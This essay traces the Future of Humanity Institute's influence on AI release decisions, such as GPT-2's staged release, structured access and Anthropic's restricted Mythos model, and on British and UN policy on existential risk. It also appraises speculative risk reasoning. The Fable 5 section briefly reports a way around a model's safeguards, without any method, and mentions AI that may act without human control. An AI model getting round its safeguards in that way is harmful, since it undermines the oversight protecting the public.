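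Even with three keys, the custodians would wrongly block 0.9 percent of urgent searches. That error rate would be excellent for ordinary policing. But if each blocked search let one attacker through, about 70 of the 8,000 would succeed, far more than the 12 it might take. The calculation also assumes that the custodians are independent. If one government appointed all five, or if they all relied on the same AI model for advice, five keys might protect people little better than one.

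Bostrom recommends starting with narrower measures in the fields where a black ball seems most likely. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needed a DNA synthesis machine. Governments could also require background checks for staff in certain laboratories and make suppliers verify their customers' identities. Such measures affect a small part of the population and leave everyone else's privacy intact, but they would not stop someone from making a bomb out of glass, metal and a battery.

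## Decisions by AI laboratories to withhold or stage a release

Some AI companies now let people use their most capable models without having a copy, much as screening DNA orders lets people use a dangerous technology without owning the synthesis machine. The institute's work on information hazards and openness seems to recommend this. But a company might also restrict a model to make money, or because its engineers are used to keeping security flaws quiet until someone has fixed them.

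Evidence that the institute influenced a decision can take three forms. Direct citation is the strongest, because the people who made or defended the decision name the work. Shared authors or staff show that an idea could have reached the laboratory, but not that it affected the decision. A resemblance between the decision and the institute's work is very weak evidence on its own, because people who face the same problem often find the same answer.

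This test will miss some influence. Sandberg writes that the institute tried to show that a neglected topic mattered and then hand it to others as it matured, so people could easily lose track of who started a successful idea. Personal contact can also look more important than it was. Demis Hassabis, of the newly founded AI company DeepMind, spoke at the institute's conference in January 2011, but we can't infer from his talk how DeepMind later decided to release its models.

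### Advice from 2018

The institute's best-documented link to the laboratories is *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), a report on how criminals, terrorists and governments might misuse AI over the following five years. It presents the results of a workshop held in Oxford in February 2017. Seven of its 26 authors, including Miles Brundage, gave the institute as an affiliation. Three worked at OpenAI: Jack Clark, Michael Page and Dario Amodei.

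AI researchers at the time published almost everything. Brundage and colleagues asked whether researchers should delay or withhold some findings, and suggested studying several arrangements. Researchers could assess the risks of a paper before publishing it, or share certain results only with organizations that had good security. Companies could offer "central access", where customers use a system without seeing its technical details. The report noted that some firms already sold services this way.

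Brundage and colleagues raised these as questions and recommended none of them. They doubted that restricting code would be enough, because well-funded attackers could steal it. They also warned companies not to cite the risk of misuse as an excuse for secrecy when the real motive was competition, and asked anyone who became less open to explain why in public. Much of their advice came from computer security, where researchers often keep a flaw private until the software's maker has had time to fix it.

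In its Charter, published later in 2018, OpenAI said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its "traditional publishing in the future" and to make sharing research on safety, policy and standards more important. It also promised to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

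Both Charter clauses resemble the institute's work. Bostrom had argued in 2017 that publishing AI science could make a race closer, while sharing safety methods was clearly good, and the 2013 race model supported merging teams. The Charter cites no one, and OpenAI says only that many people inside and outside the company gave feedback. The evidence of the institute's influence is therefore limited to this resemblance and the fact that three OpenAI employees had worked on the misuse report.

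The promise to help a rival also left OpenAI to decide whether the rival was safe enough and close enough to success. In April 2026 the company issued new principles that omit the promise (Euronews, 2026). Earlier that month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that makes people do crazy things. His solution was to share the technology broadly so that nobody has the ring. His view is closer to the case for openness than to Bostrom's hope for one careful leader.

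### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. It had trained four sizes but released only the smallest, because it feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others by email or flood social media with abuse. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, describe how the rest followed over nine months:

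| 2019 | Size released (parameters) | Released alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | The announcement |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes, to help people detect machine-written text |
| August | 774 million | First version of OpenAI's report on the release |
| November | 1.5 billion | Updated report |

OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2, and the link to the institute's staff is strong. Brundage had moved from the institute to OpenAI, and he, Clark and Amodei all co-wrote the announcement. But OpenAI called the policy an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security.

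During the delay, OpenAI monitored online forums where people had organized disinformation and hate campaigns. It found some discussion of misusing GPT-2 but no clear sign that anyone in these forums was doing so. Most of those discussing it understood little about machine learning, and their interest had declined by mid-May. OpenAI thought press coverage of its warning had prompted the discussion, which would make the warning an attention hazard in Bostrom's terms. It also admitted that it could not see what the most skilled attackers were doing, and it knew that several governments had experimented with language models.

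Some critics thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, at first said that models like OpenAI's were not dangerous. When his own team published one, he accepted that there were dangers but argued for more openness because researchers need access to a tool to guard against its misuse. OpenAI gave only four universities and institutes early access to its larger models, after long negotiations over legal agreements. Other outside researchers who wanted to study such models before release had to build their own.

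*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access. Otherwise researchers may worry that a company will cut them off if they publish unflattering results.

Other people could also reproduce the work. A student in Munich built his own version and planned to release it, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Two master's students at Brown University released theirs, partly to show how easy it was to build. Any of them could release a model without the others' agreement, so the Munich student's restraint could not keep such a model private, as the unilateralist's curse predicts.

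OpenAI overestimated the danger of GPT-2, which is tiny by today's standards. Anyone can now download far more capable models. The delay probably prevented little harm, since OpenAI saw almost no misuse during it and the Brown students released their own version before it ended. The delay was more useful as practice, because it made researchers discuss how to release a model that might really be dangerous. But it also made later warnings easier to dismiss. When Anthropic withheld a model in 2026, people on Reddit brought up GPT-2 and asked whether the warnings were hype or marketing, according to InfoQ (2026).

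### Whom does publication help?

The argument over GPT-2's release relied heavily on comparisons with computer security. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Shevlane and Dafoe, who both worked at the institute's governance center, asked whether those comparisons hold for AI. They cite Bostrom's papers on information hazards and openness.

Shevlane and Dafoe compare how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. A publication helps only those attackers who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it themselves, a range they call the "Goldilocks zone". Suppose that 1,000 people want to misuse a technique. If 50 could discover it alone and 700 could not follow a research paper about it, publishing the paper helps the other 250. If the researchers also release a simple program that only 300 could not use, they help 650.

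Publication also helps defenders if they did not already know about the danger, a good defense exists, and people can put it in place easily. Software flaws tend to meet these conditions, because programmers can often write a patch within weeks and send it to every user over the internet. By contrast, when a researcher showed in 2003 how to make a building's master key from an ordinary key, owners had no simple remedy except replacing the locks. A design for enriching uranium helps someone build a bomb but doesn't help anyone defend against one.

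Shevlane and Dafoe think the weaknesses that AI exploits are often harder to fix than flaws in software. Criminals had recently used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice over the telephone, and no software patch can stop people from recognizing each other by voice. Programs that detect AI-generated speech might help, but using them could require companies to monitor phone calls. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often in AI than in computer security. They considered only misuse, so research that increases it might still be worth publishing for its other benefits.

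They also reject the common excuse that someone else will soon publish the same result, and advise researchers to ask what decision they would want the entire field to make. This resembles the principle of conformity because it discourages each laboratory from treating the others' likely behavior as permission to publish.

### Access without possession

Withholding part of a system also rarely separates good uses from bad ones. Microsoft researchers once released a chatbot without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because they feared it would say offensive things. Users could either do nothing with it or find replacement code online and use it for anything. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) argues that developers should instead let people use a system without giving them a copy.

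Limiting how an AI system is used takes two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use the system and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop people from removing those limits, for instance by retraining the model. Both are easier to apply when the model stays on the developer's computers. OpenAI allowed customers to use GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, to extract keywords from a passage, banned its use for spam, and considered its use for social media posts case by case. It could also monitor use and block anyone who broke the rules.

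By this definition, GPT-2 was not structured access. Its smaller versions were worse at everything, including harmless tasks, and people who downloaded them could change them as they liked. A hosted model also needs good security. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, but the model's weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

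One objection to structured access is that it gives AI companies too much power, especially when they profit from the access they grant. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules. Like Bostrom, he also doubts that free copies spread power evenly. For example, an employee with surveillance software can't use it on the boss. But a free copy at least lets people work without the AI company's permission, and they lose this freedom if nobody sets up that outside oversight.

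Shevlane cites Bostrom's 2019 paper, which discussed structured transparency, and thanks Bostrom for comments, so the theory has a direct link to the institute. Companies were already selling such services when Shevlane gave them a name and a safety argument for the practice. OpenAI had launched its GPT-3 service in 2020, partly for commercial reasons.

### Mythos and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It did not release the model to the public, but shared it through Project Glasswing, whose home page lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic gave access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software.

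Anthropic wanted defenders to have a head start. It said that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. In June, it expected many rivals to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, accepted the case for giving the software industry time to prepare.

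Brundage and colleagues had described much the same arrangement eight years earlier. One of their examples was AI research on hacking that trusted organizations could share to find flaws but that would be harmful if it spread more widely. Amodei and Clark, two of the co-authors, later helped found Anthropic.

The evidence of danger was much stronger for Mythos than for GPT-2. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reported that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the British government's simulated cyberattacks. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. In total, the project's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software.

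Anthropic also used Mythos to scan over 1,000 open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers. By May the model had reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,587 as real, but rated only 1,094 as serious. Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

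Solaiman and colleagues spent 2019 looking for misuse and found little, whereas Anthropic faced more real flaws than people could fix. On 2 June 2026 it extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

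Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells information about security flaws, has been the project's most persistent critic. By November Anthropic reported 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software, and had listed 7,349 of them in a public ledger. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives Garrity's breakdown of the ledger:

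- 4,866 reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed
- 1,654 duplicates
- 419 withdrawn
- 217 fixed
- 193 not yet reported to maintainers

Only 15 of the fixes had appeared since early September. At that rate, maintainers would need almost 50 years to deal with the flaws already reported to them. The real rate is probably higher, because the ledger is incomplete. Mozilla alone fixed more flaws in Firefox than the ledger lists for the entire open-source effort, and Garrity counted 442 published flaws that he could attribute to Anthropic. Even a much faster rate would leave a long backlog.

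Garrity (2026) also thinks Anthropic exaggerated how serious the flaws were. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* compares the ratings of flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 percent. In October Anthropic began to let maintainers request scans and check the results themselves, which moved more of the work to them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, examined 34 of the 45 reports he had received and found that 19 were not security flaws and six were real but minor.

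*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) adds that attackers had used only two of the 442 published flaws. Garrity takes this as a sign that the danger was smaller than Anthropic claimed. This is weak evidence, because defenders learned about these flaws first, and it can't show what attackers would have found with access to Mythos.

By Shevlane and Dafoe's standard, software is one of the best areas for giving defenders information, because patches are easy to distribute. But developers still have to write the patches, and Anthropic said that serious flaws found by Mythos took an average of two weeks to patch. Defenders' head start may also be nearly over. Barry estimated that open models are six or seven months behind on cybersecurity, in which case some should match the April model by about November.

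### From limited to general release

On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Fable 5, to the public. Fable 5 passes questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older model, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Approved organizations received Mythos 5, the same model without some of the safeguards. This is almost exactly what Shevlane described as structured access, since what people can do with the model depends on who they are.

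Only a week before launching Fable, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built the safeguards that a general release would need. It later said that it had spent the weeks before the launch testing Fable's safeguards with outside experts, so they must have existed in some form when it made the earlier statement. But outsiders had little time to judge whether they were good enough.

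On 12 June the American government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It argued that the method was narrow and had revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic restored access on 1 July. By then it had tightened its safeguards and offered the government more early access to its models, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*.

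The shutdown may have been unjustified, but it was possible only because Anthropic had kept the models on its own servers. Nobody could have recalled GPT-2 after the Brown students published their version. Keeping models on a company's servers also makes users depend on both the company and the government. In this case, most users lost access because of a safety concern that the government had not publicly explained.

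Most leading AI companies now have safety frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they will test for and the safeguards a model needs if it has them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. In 2025 these policies usually led companies to release models publicly with added safeguards. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that May with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or similar weapons. OpenAI took comparable precautions with ChatGPT agent in July. Anthropic was more cautious with Mythos Preview, which it did not release to the public.

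Companies write these frameworks themselves and can change them. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This is nearly the opposite of the Charter's promise to help a careful rival, and Armstrong's race model predicts this behavior from competitors. In its public policy agenda, OpenAI now supports state measures in California, New York and Illinois that emphasize public reporting on catastrophic risks and penalties for developers that fail to meet their responsibilities.

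### Security practice, profit or the institute?

Ordinary security practice explains most of the procedure in these cases. Anthropic follows the software industry's convention of publishing a flaw 90 days after its discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner. This convention doesn't explain why Anthropic withheld the model itself, because it applies to individual flaws, and security researchers often publish the tools they use to find flaws.

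Commercial motives explain why the models stayed on company servers. A hosted model is harder to copy, and the company can charge for every use, so a firm unconcerned with safety might make the same choice. Fable 5 cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5* reported that Anthropic was also preparing for a possible stock market listing. Describing a model as too dangerous to release attracts attention, and this one may also have been too expensive to offer widely at first.

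Profit is a less convincing reason for the delay. Anthropic turned away most potential customers for nine weeks, and it promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Some of this may have been marketing, but a company interested only in revenue would probably not have kept so many customers waiting.

The institute's influence is clearest in the 2018 report and in the careers of the people who wrote it. Anthropic's updates on Glasswing do not mention the institute, although giving defenders a head start is an example of differential technological development. The institute's influence also overlaps with that of computer security, because Brundage and colleagues urged AI researchers to borrow from that field. Without them, companies would probably still have kept their best models on their own servers, but might have been slower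 to accept possible misuse as a reason to delay a release.

Brundage and colleagues also wanted companies to explain such decisions publicly so that others could check whether the reasons were genuine. Anthropic has partly done this with Glasswing, and Garrity based much of his criticism on the ledger the company published.

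## Influence on governments and international bodies

The institute's ideas are easier to trace in government than in AI companies, because parliaments publish the evidence they receive and international bodies usually name the people who write for them. The signs of influence are again citation, shared staff and mere resemblance.

### The governance program

Sandberg writes that the institute came to think a technical solution to AI safety might not be enough, because somebody would still have to make sure developers used it. The political scientist Allan Dafoe joined from Yale in 2017 and set up the Governance of AI Program, which grew into the institute's largest team.

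Dafoe drafted a research agenda that July and finished the first full version in August 2018. Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018) starts from the premise that experts expect superhuman AI in strategically important areas within decades. According to CISAC's *Governing the AI Revolution*, the abstract of a talk he gave at Stanford, he thought researchers should study what AI will be able to do, then who the relevant actors are and how they could avoid an arms race, and then what options exist for governing AI globally. He thought they had to find answers by an "unknown, but plausibly impending, deadline". The 2013 race model had treated the competitors as identical except in capability, while Dafoe wanted to know who they were and what they wanted.

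The program became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in 2018 and left Oxford in 2021. Sandberg says it left to escape the philosophy faculty's bureaucracy. The announcement at the time, *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, attributes the move to Dafoe's chance to take a senior role at DeepMind. If he took it, the center could keep its Oxford status only if he also kept his university job, and the university would not let him hold both. The announcement also mentions lower administrative costs, so both accounts may be true.

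GovAI, describing its own work, says that the 2018 agenda "helped define and shape" its field. Its people clearly hold a wide range of positions. The table lists these as of late 2026, mostly from GovAI's *Team* page.

| Person | Earlier work | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Allan Dafoe | Founded GovAI | Senior director of frontier strategy and governance, Google DeepMind |
| Jade Leung | Helped to found GovAI and led its research | Vice-chair, UK AI Security Institute |
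| Ben Garfinkel | Researcher at the institute | Executive director, GovAI |
| Toby Shevlane | Theory of structured access | Chief executive of Mantic, an AI forecasting company |
| Cullen O'Keefe | Plan for sharing windfall profits from AI | Director of research, Institute for Law & AI |
| Jeffrey Ding | 2018 report on China's AI capabilities | Assistant professor, George Washington University |

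GovAI also trains people for government. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), GovAI received 18,000 applications for its three-month fellowships in 2025, and about 60 percent of former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing. It has lent staff to the British technology department and to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Markus Anderljung, its principal researcher, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the European Union's code of practice for the most powerful AI models, which explains how companies can meet their duties under the AI Act.

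These careers are good evidence that the institute supplied governments with advisers, but weaker evidence that it supplied them with macrostrategy research, because much of what GovAI now studies is far from the subjects of Bostrom's papers. In 2025, for example, it studied the cost of building data centers in the United Arab Emirates and the effect of AI on lawyers' productivity.

### Evidence to Parliament and *Future Proof*

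In 2014, the annual report of the British government's chief scientific adviser included a chapter by the institute's Nick Beckstead and Toby Ord on managing existential risks from new technologies. Sandberg lists eight staff members whom the British Parliament invited to speak, including Bostrom, Ord and Dafoe. Some junior researchers also spent time working in government on technology policy.

*Three lines of defence*, Ord's 2021 written evidence to a parliamentary inquiry, recommended that the government adopt a structure common in finance for handling extreme risks. In a bank, the people who take risks manage them day to day, a separate risk office checks their work, and auditors check both. The idea was to give somebody in government the job of noticing when a department had neglected a danger.

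In June 2021 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and colleagues, 2021), a report by eleven people, several of them from the institute. It set out how Britain could become more resilient to extreme risks, with proposals on risk management, AI, biosecurity and research. Axios wrote in *The world needs a chief risk officer* (2021) that leaders around the world should have to read it, and the Paymaster General, a government minister, mentioned it favorably in a speech.

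The speech praising *Future Proof* does not show that the government adopted its recommendations, and the timing makes it hard to credit the report with what the government did next. Ord's *Extreme Risks Working Paper 2021-1* (2021) quotes the Integrated Review of security and foreign policy, in which the government had already called for national planning to cover "low-probability, catastrophic-impact threats" and promised a resilience strategy that year. The government had therefore accepted the general aim before *Future Proof* appeared. It may have done so partly on Ord's advice, since the biographical notes on the report's lead authors, Ord and Mercer, list the Prime Minister's Office and the Cabinet Office among the bodies Ord had advised.

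Supporters of *Future Proof* also point to the National AI Strategy of September 2021, which ended with a section on the risks of artificial general intelligence. The section raises concerns similar to the report's, but this doesn't show that the report influenced it. A later paper from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, still recommended the proposals in *Future Proof* to the government, which suggests that ministers had not yet adopted all of them.

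### The AI Security Institute

Britain's most important step was to create the AI Safety Institute, a government body for testing advanced AI. The government announced it around the time of the international summit it held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and later renamed it the AI Security Institute.

The AI Security Institute is linked to Oxford through Jade Leung. According to GovAI's *Jade Leung*, she helped start GovAI while it was part of the Future of Humanity Institute, co-wrote *Future Proof*, and then led governance work at OpenAI. She became the new AI Security Institute's chief technology officer, and in 2025 she also became the prime minister's adviser on AI. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) credits her with a leading role in establishing the institute and building up its technical research. At the end of September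 2026 she gave up both full-time posts to become its vice-chair and a security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce.

By then the AI Security Institute was briefing the prime minister directly. Its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, warned him about the growing risks in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), and Burnham had the letter published on 30 November. Woollacott, in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (2026), reports its finding that the length of hacking tasks AI can complete alone had been doubling every eight months, but that by February 2026 the doubling time had fallen below five months.

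Burnham told a parliamentary committee the same day that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, and that people must always keep control of it. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says he will use Britain's G20 presidency to seek an international agreement on AI safety. The AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, and has offered to test companies' models independently.

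Much of this could have come from *Superintelligence*, but the announcement doesn't mention the Oxford institute or use the term "existential risk". The mathematician I. J. Good wrote about the worry over self-improving machines in 1965, before either the institute or the term existed. Burnham also had a more immediate reason to act, because hackers had just attacked Britain's welfare department, probably with the help of AI. The evidence of influence is therefore strong for the staffing of the AI Security Institute but weak for the policy Burnham announced.

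### The United Nations

Bostrom spoke at the United Nations in October 2015 about AI and international security. In 2017, Andrew Snyder-Beattie represented the institute at a meeting on the Biological Weapons Convention in Geneva, and the institute took part in a workshop with Finland's foreign ministry that led to the report *Existential Risk: Diplomacy and Governance*.

The term reached a much wider official audience through the *Human Development Report*, the UN Development Programme's survey of how well people live around the world. The 2020 edition included six pages by Ord on existential risks to humanity, and the 2021/2022 edition included another of his essays, *What kind of institution is needed for existential security?* (2022). Both are signed contributions, so they show that the UN was willing to publish the idea, not that it adopted it as policy.

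The Secretary-General's own report, *Our Common Agenda* (2021), is better evidence of influence. Member states had asked António Guterres for recommendations on the UN's future, and he consulted outside experts, including Ord. According to *Major UN report discusses existential risk and future generations (summary)*, Ord stressed that "future generations" does not just mean young people, and that international institutions should start addressing risks even worse than COVID-19. The report discusses both subjects. Many other people also advised Guterres, but the institute's central concept appears in an official document after one of its researchers gave advice on it.

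The British prime minister also quoted Ord's book *The Precipice* to the UN General Assembly. Sandberg counts this among the institute's successes, though quoting the book does not show that the government accepted its argument.

### Which ideas governments took up

"Existential risk" has influenced governments and international bodies far more than the institute's other concepts. Sandberg says *The Precipice* influenced policy in Britain and at the UN. He calls the paper on the vulnerable world hypothesis widely debated but names no government that acted on it, and he names none in his account of the unilateralist's curse and the principle of conformity. On information hazards, he says the institute's researchers helped other organizations with their policies, but he doesn't name the organizations.

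Some political practices and plans only resemble the institute's ideas. Governments that negotiate before acting could be said to follow the principle of conformity, but they did so long before 2016. Burnham's plan for common AI standards is a far milder form of global governance than the kind Bostrom thought a vulnerable world might need.

One likely reason for the difference is that a government can begin to address existential risk with small steps, such as adding it to a list of dangers and paying for some research. The vulnerable world hypothesis, by contrast, supports limits on national sovereignty and much more surveillance, which few politicians would want to defend. Under the principle of conformity, a country should hold back when most others disagree, even if it is sure that it is right.

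The people advising governments also changed the concept to suit their audience. *Future Proof* is about "extreme risks", which include disasters far short of extinction. A government has good reason to prepare for these even if it gives no weight to people who might live millions of years from now, so it can follow the advice without accepting the argument in *Astronomical Waste*.

A 2025 GovAI study illustrates how far the scale has shifted. Luca Righetti estimated the danger if AI helped many more science graduates make a virus as complex as influenza and plan an attack with it. In his model, a 10-percentage-point increase in the share who could make such a virus might raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15 to 1 percent, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year. The scenario resembles Bostrom's type-1 vulnerability, but Righetti's figures imply about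 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, roughly 1/850 of the 1.2 billion in Bostrom's definition of devastation. Officials can compare 12,000 deaths a year with the toll of other dangers, which is harder to do for the end of civilization.

### A small network

Critics describe this influence as the work of a small, well-funded network. Hobson and Corry fear a security elite that speaks for all of humanity, and their concern applies to advisers as much as to the operators of a surveillance system. *Democratising Risk* argued that more people should have a say in such decisions.

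The funding was concentrated. Open Philanthropy paid for most of the institute's expansion, and the EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI* page lists nearly $3 million in Open Philanthropy grants to GovAI by July 2022, about four-fifths of the total listed. Open Philanthropy, by then renamed Coefficient Giving, was still a funder in 2025, when GovAI spent $11.9 million.

The same people also tend to recommend each other. The Cambridge paper on the resilience strategy told the government that Britain had world-class experts on extreme risks, and named its own center and the Oxford institute as examples. It also recommended *Future Proof*, which staff from both had helped to write. This doesn't make the advice wrong, but a minister who heard it from three organizations might have given their agreement too much weight, thinking that three independent groups had reached the same conclusion.

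Another concern is GovAI's links to companies. When GovAI announced that Dafoe would help to lead it while working at DeepMind, one commenter called this a severe conflict of interest, because regulation could reduce the value of DeepMind's owner, Alphabet. The commenter also recommended a podcast interview with Mohamed Abdalla about his paper comparing large technology companies' influence on academics with that of the tobacco industry. GovAI replied that people would withdraw from decisions in which they had a clear conflict, and that no single sector would have a majority on its board. It later published a conflict-of-interest policy. Such rules work well for a ranking of AI companies, where the conflict is obvious, but less well for the choice of what to study.

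The reply to the critics is that governments chose the advice on its merits. Ministers had just seen in the pandemic how much harm a neglected risk could do, and the institute's researchers had been studying such risks for years. During the pandemic they also produced forecasts and policy analysis for several governments. The AI Security Institute has lasted under three prime ministers from two parties, any of whom could have closed it. Akin Gump's *First Cabinet-Level UK AI Minister* (2026) reports that Burnham instead gave AI a cabinet minister when he took office in July.

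The uneven record partly supports this reply. If the network could get governments to adopt any idea it liked, they would probably have made more use of the vulnerable world hypothesis, which came from the institute's own director. Governments seem to have adopted the ideas that helped with problems they already recognized. But they could choose only among the available advisers, and a few donors had paid to train many of them.

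## Whether strategy reasoned without data can be trusted

Governments sometimes adopt bad advice, so the institute's influence is no evidence that its reasoning was sound. Most of its macrostrategy papers rely on argument and rough estimates, because nobody can run experiments on the long-run future. Critics doubt that this method can do much better than guesswork, and several of the most careful critics worked at the institute.

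### The case for the method

Sandberg argues that rough numbers can settle a question when one factor is many orders of magnitude larger than another. Suppose one benefit is estimated at a trillion lives and a competing one at a thousand. Even if the first estimate is a thousand times too high and the second a thousand times too low, the first benefit is still a thousand times larger.

Bostrom's 2013 paper on existential risk contains an accidental test of this argument. As Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp quote him in *Democratising Risk*, he gave a 1 percent chance to a future with 10⁵⁴ people. He concluded that cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰. But multiplying the figures they quote gives 10³², a trillion times as many, so at least one of the numbers is wrong. The benefit is still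 enormous either way, but mistakes are easy to miss when nothing depends on the exact figure.

A wide margin of error doesn't help if the list of factors is incomplete, which is the worry behind cluelessness. In the vaccine example, a danger the foundation had not considered turned a gain into a loss, and no margin around the first estimate would have revealed it.

The institute's second tool was exploratory engineering, Drexler's way of using known physics to study machines that nobody can build yet. A design that needs only known materials and forces gives a lower bound on what future engineers should be able to achieve. Armstrong and Sandberg used this approach in 2013 to study how a civilization could spread between galaxies. They found that the lack of any visible sign of such expansion may be much more puzzling than earlier researchers thought.

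A lower bound on what is possible doesn't establish how likely it is. In 2018 Sandberg, Drexler and Ord returned to the question of why we see no other civilizations, and examined the uncertainty in estimates of how common they are. Suppose scientists are evenly split between a theory on which the galaxy has 20 civilizations and one on which it has only ours. The average is about ten, but there is a 50 percent chance that we are alone. They concluded that even someone with optimistic assumptions can't easily rule out a very empty universe. The absence of signs of other civilizations is then much weaker evidence that some disaster awaits advanced ones.

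Sandberg's remaining argument is that somebody has to start on a neglected topic before there are data or an established method. He also thinks the best project is often many times better than the second best, so finding it is worth a lot of effort. A planner who can't tell two projects apart will pick the worse one half the time and lose, on average, half the difference in value between them. Finding out which is better is therefore worth at most that much.

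When data existed, the institute's researchers used them. During the pandemic they helped estimate how well different government measures worked against COVID-19, in a paper that Sandberg counts among the ten most cited in the history of *Science*. One researcher also helped compile a record of dangerous germs escaping from laboratories. These projects show that the staff could do empirical work, but this doesn't make the speculative papers more reliable.

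### When the argument itself may be wrong

The institute's best piece of self-criticism began as a paper about other people's risk estimates. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, which reached a journal in 2010, considered reports that put the chance of a catastrophe extremely low. Such a report gives the chance of catastrophe only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

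P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a one in 1,000 chance of disaster if it does. The second part of the formula is then

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001, or one in a million

The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all the risk comes from the possibility of a mistake, so making the original calculation more precise would achieve very little.

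An error rate of one in 1,000 is probably too low an estimate for scientific arguments. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1 to 2 percent of the time, even though lives depend on it. Mistakes can also lie in the model, as with the Castle Bravo bomb, or in the underlying theory. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating.

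Their main case was the fear that particle colliders might destroy the planet. A study for an American collider put the risk from strange matter below two in a billion per year, but its argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent. The study wrongly treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although anyone able to ask the question must live on a planet that has survived. The collider ran for five years before Max Tegmark and Bostrom noticed the mistake.

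The authors then considered the larger collider at CERN, near Geneva. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low. But a flawed safety argument is by itself little reason to expect a disaster. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the earlier study, their new upper limit on the risk was lower than the original, at less than one in a trillion per year.

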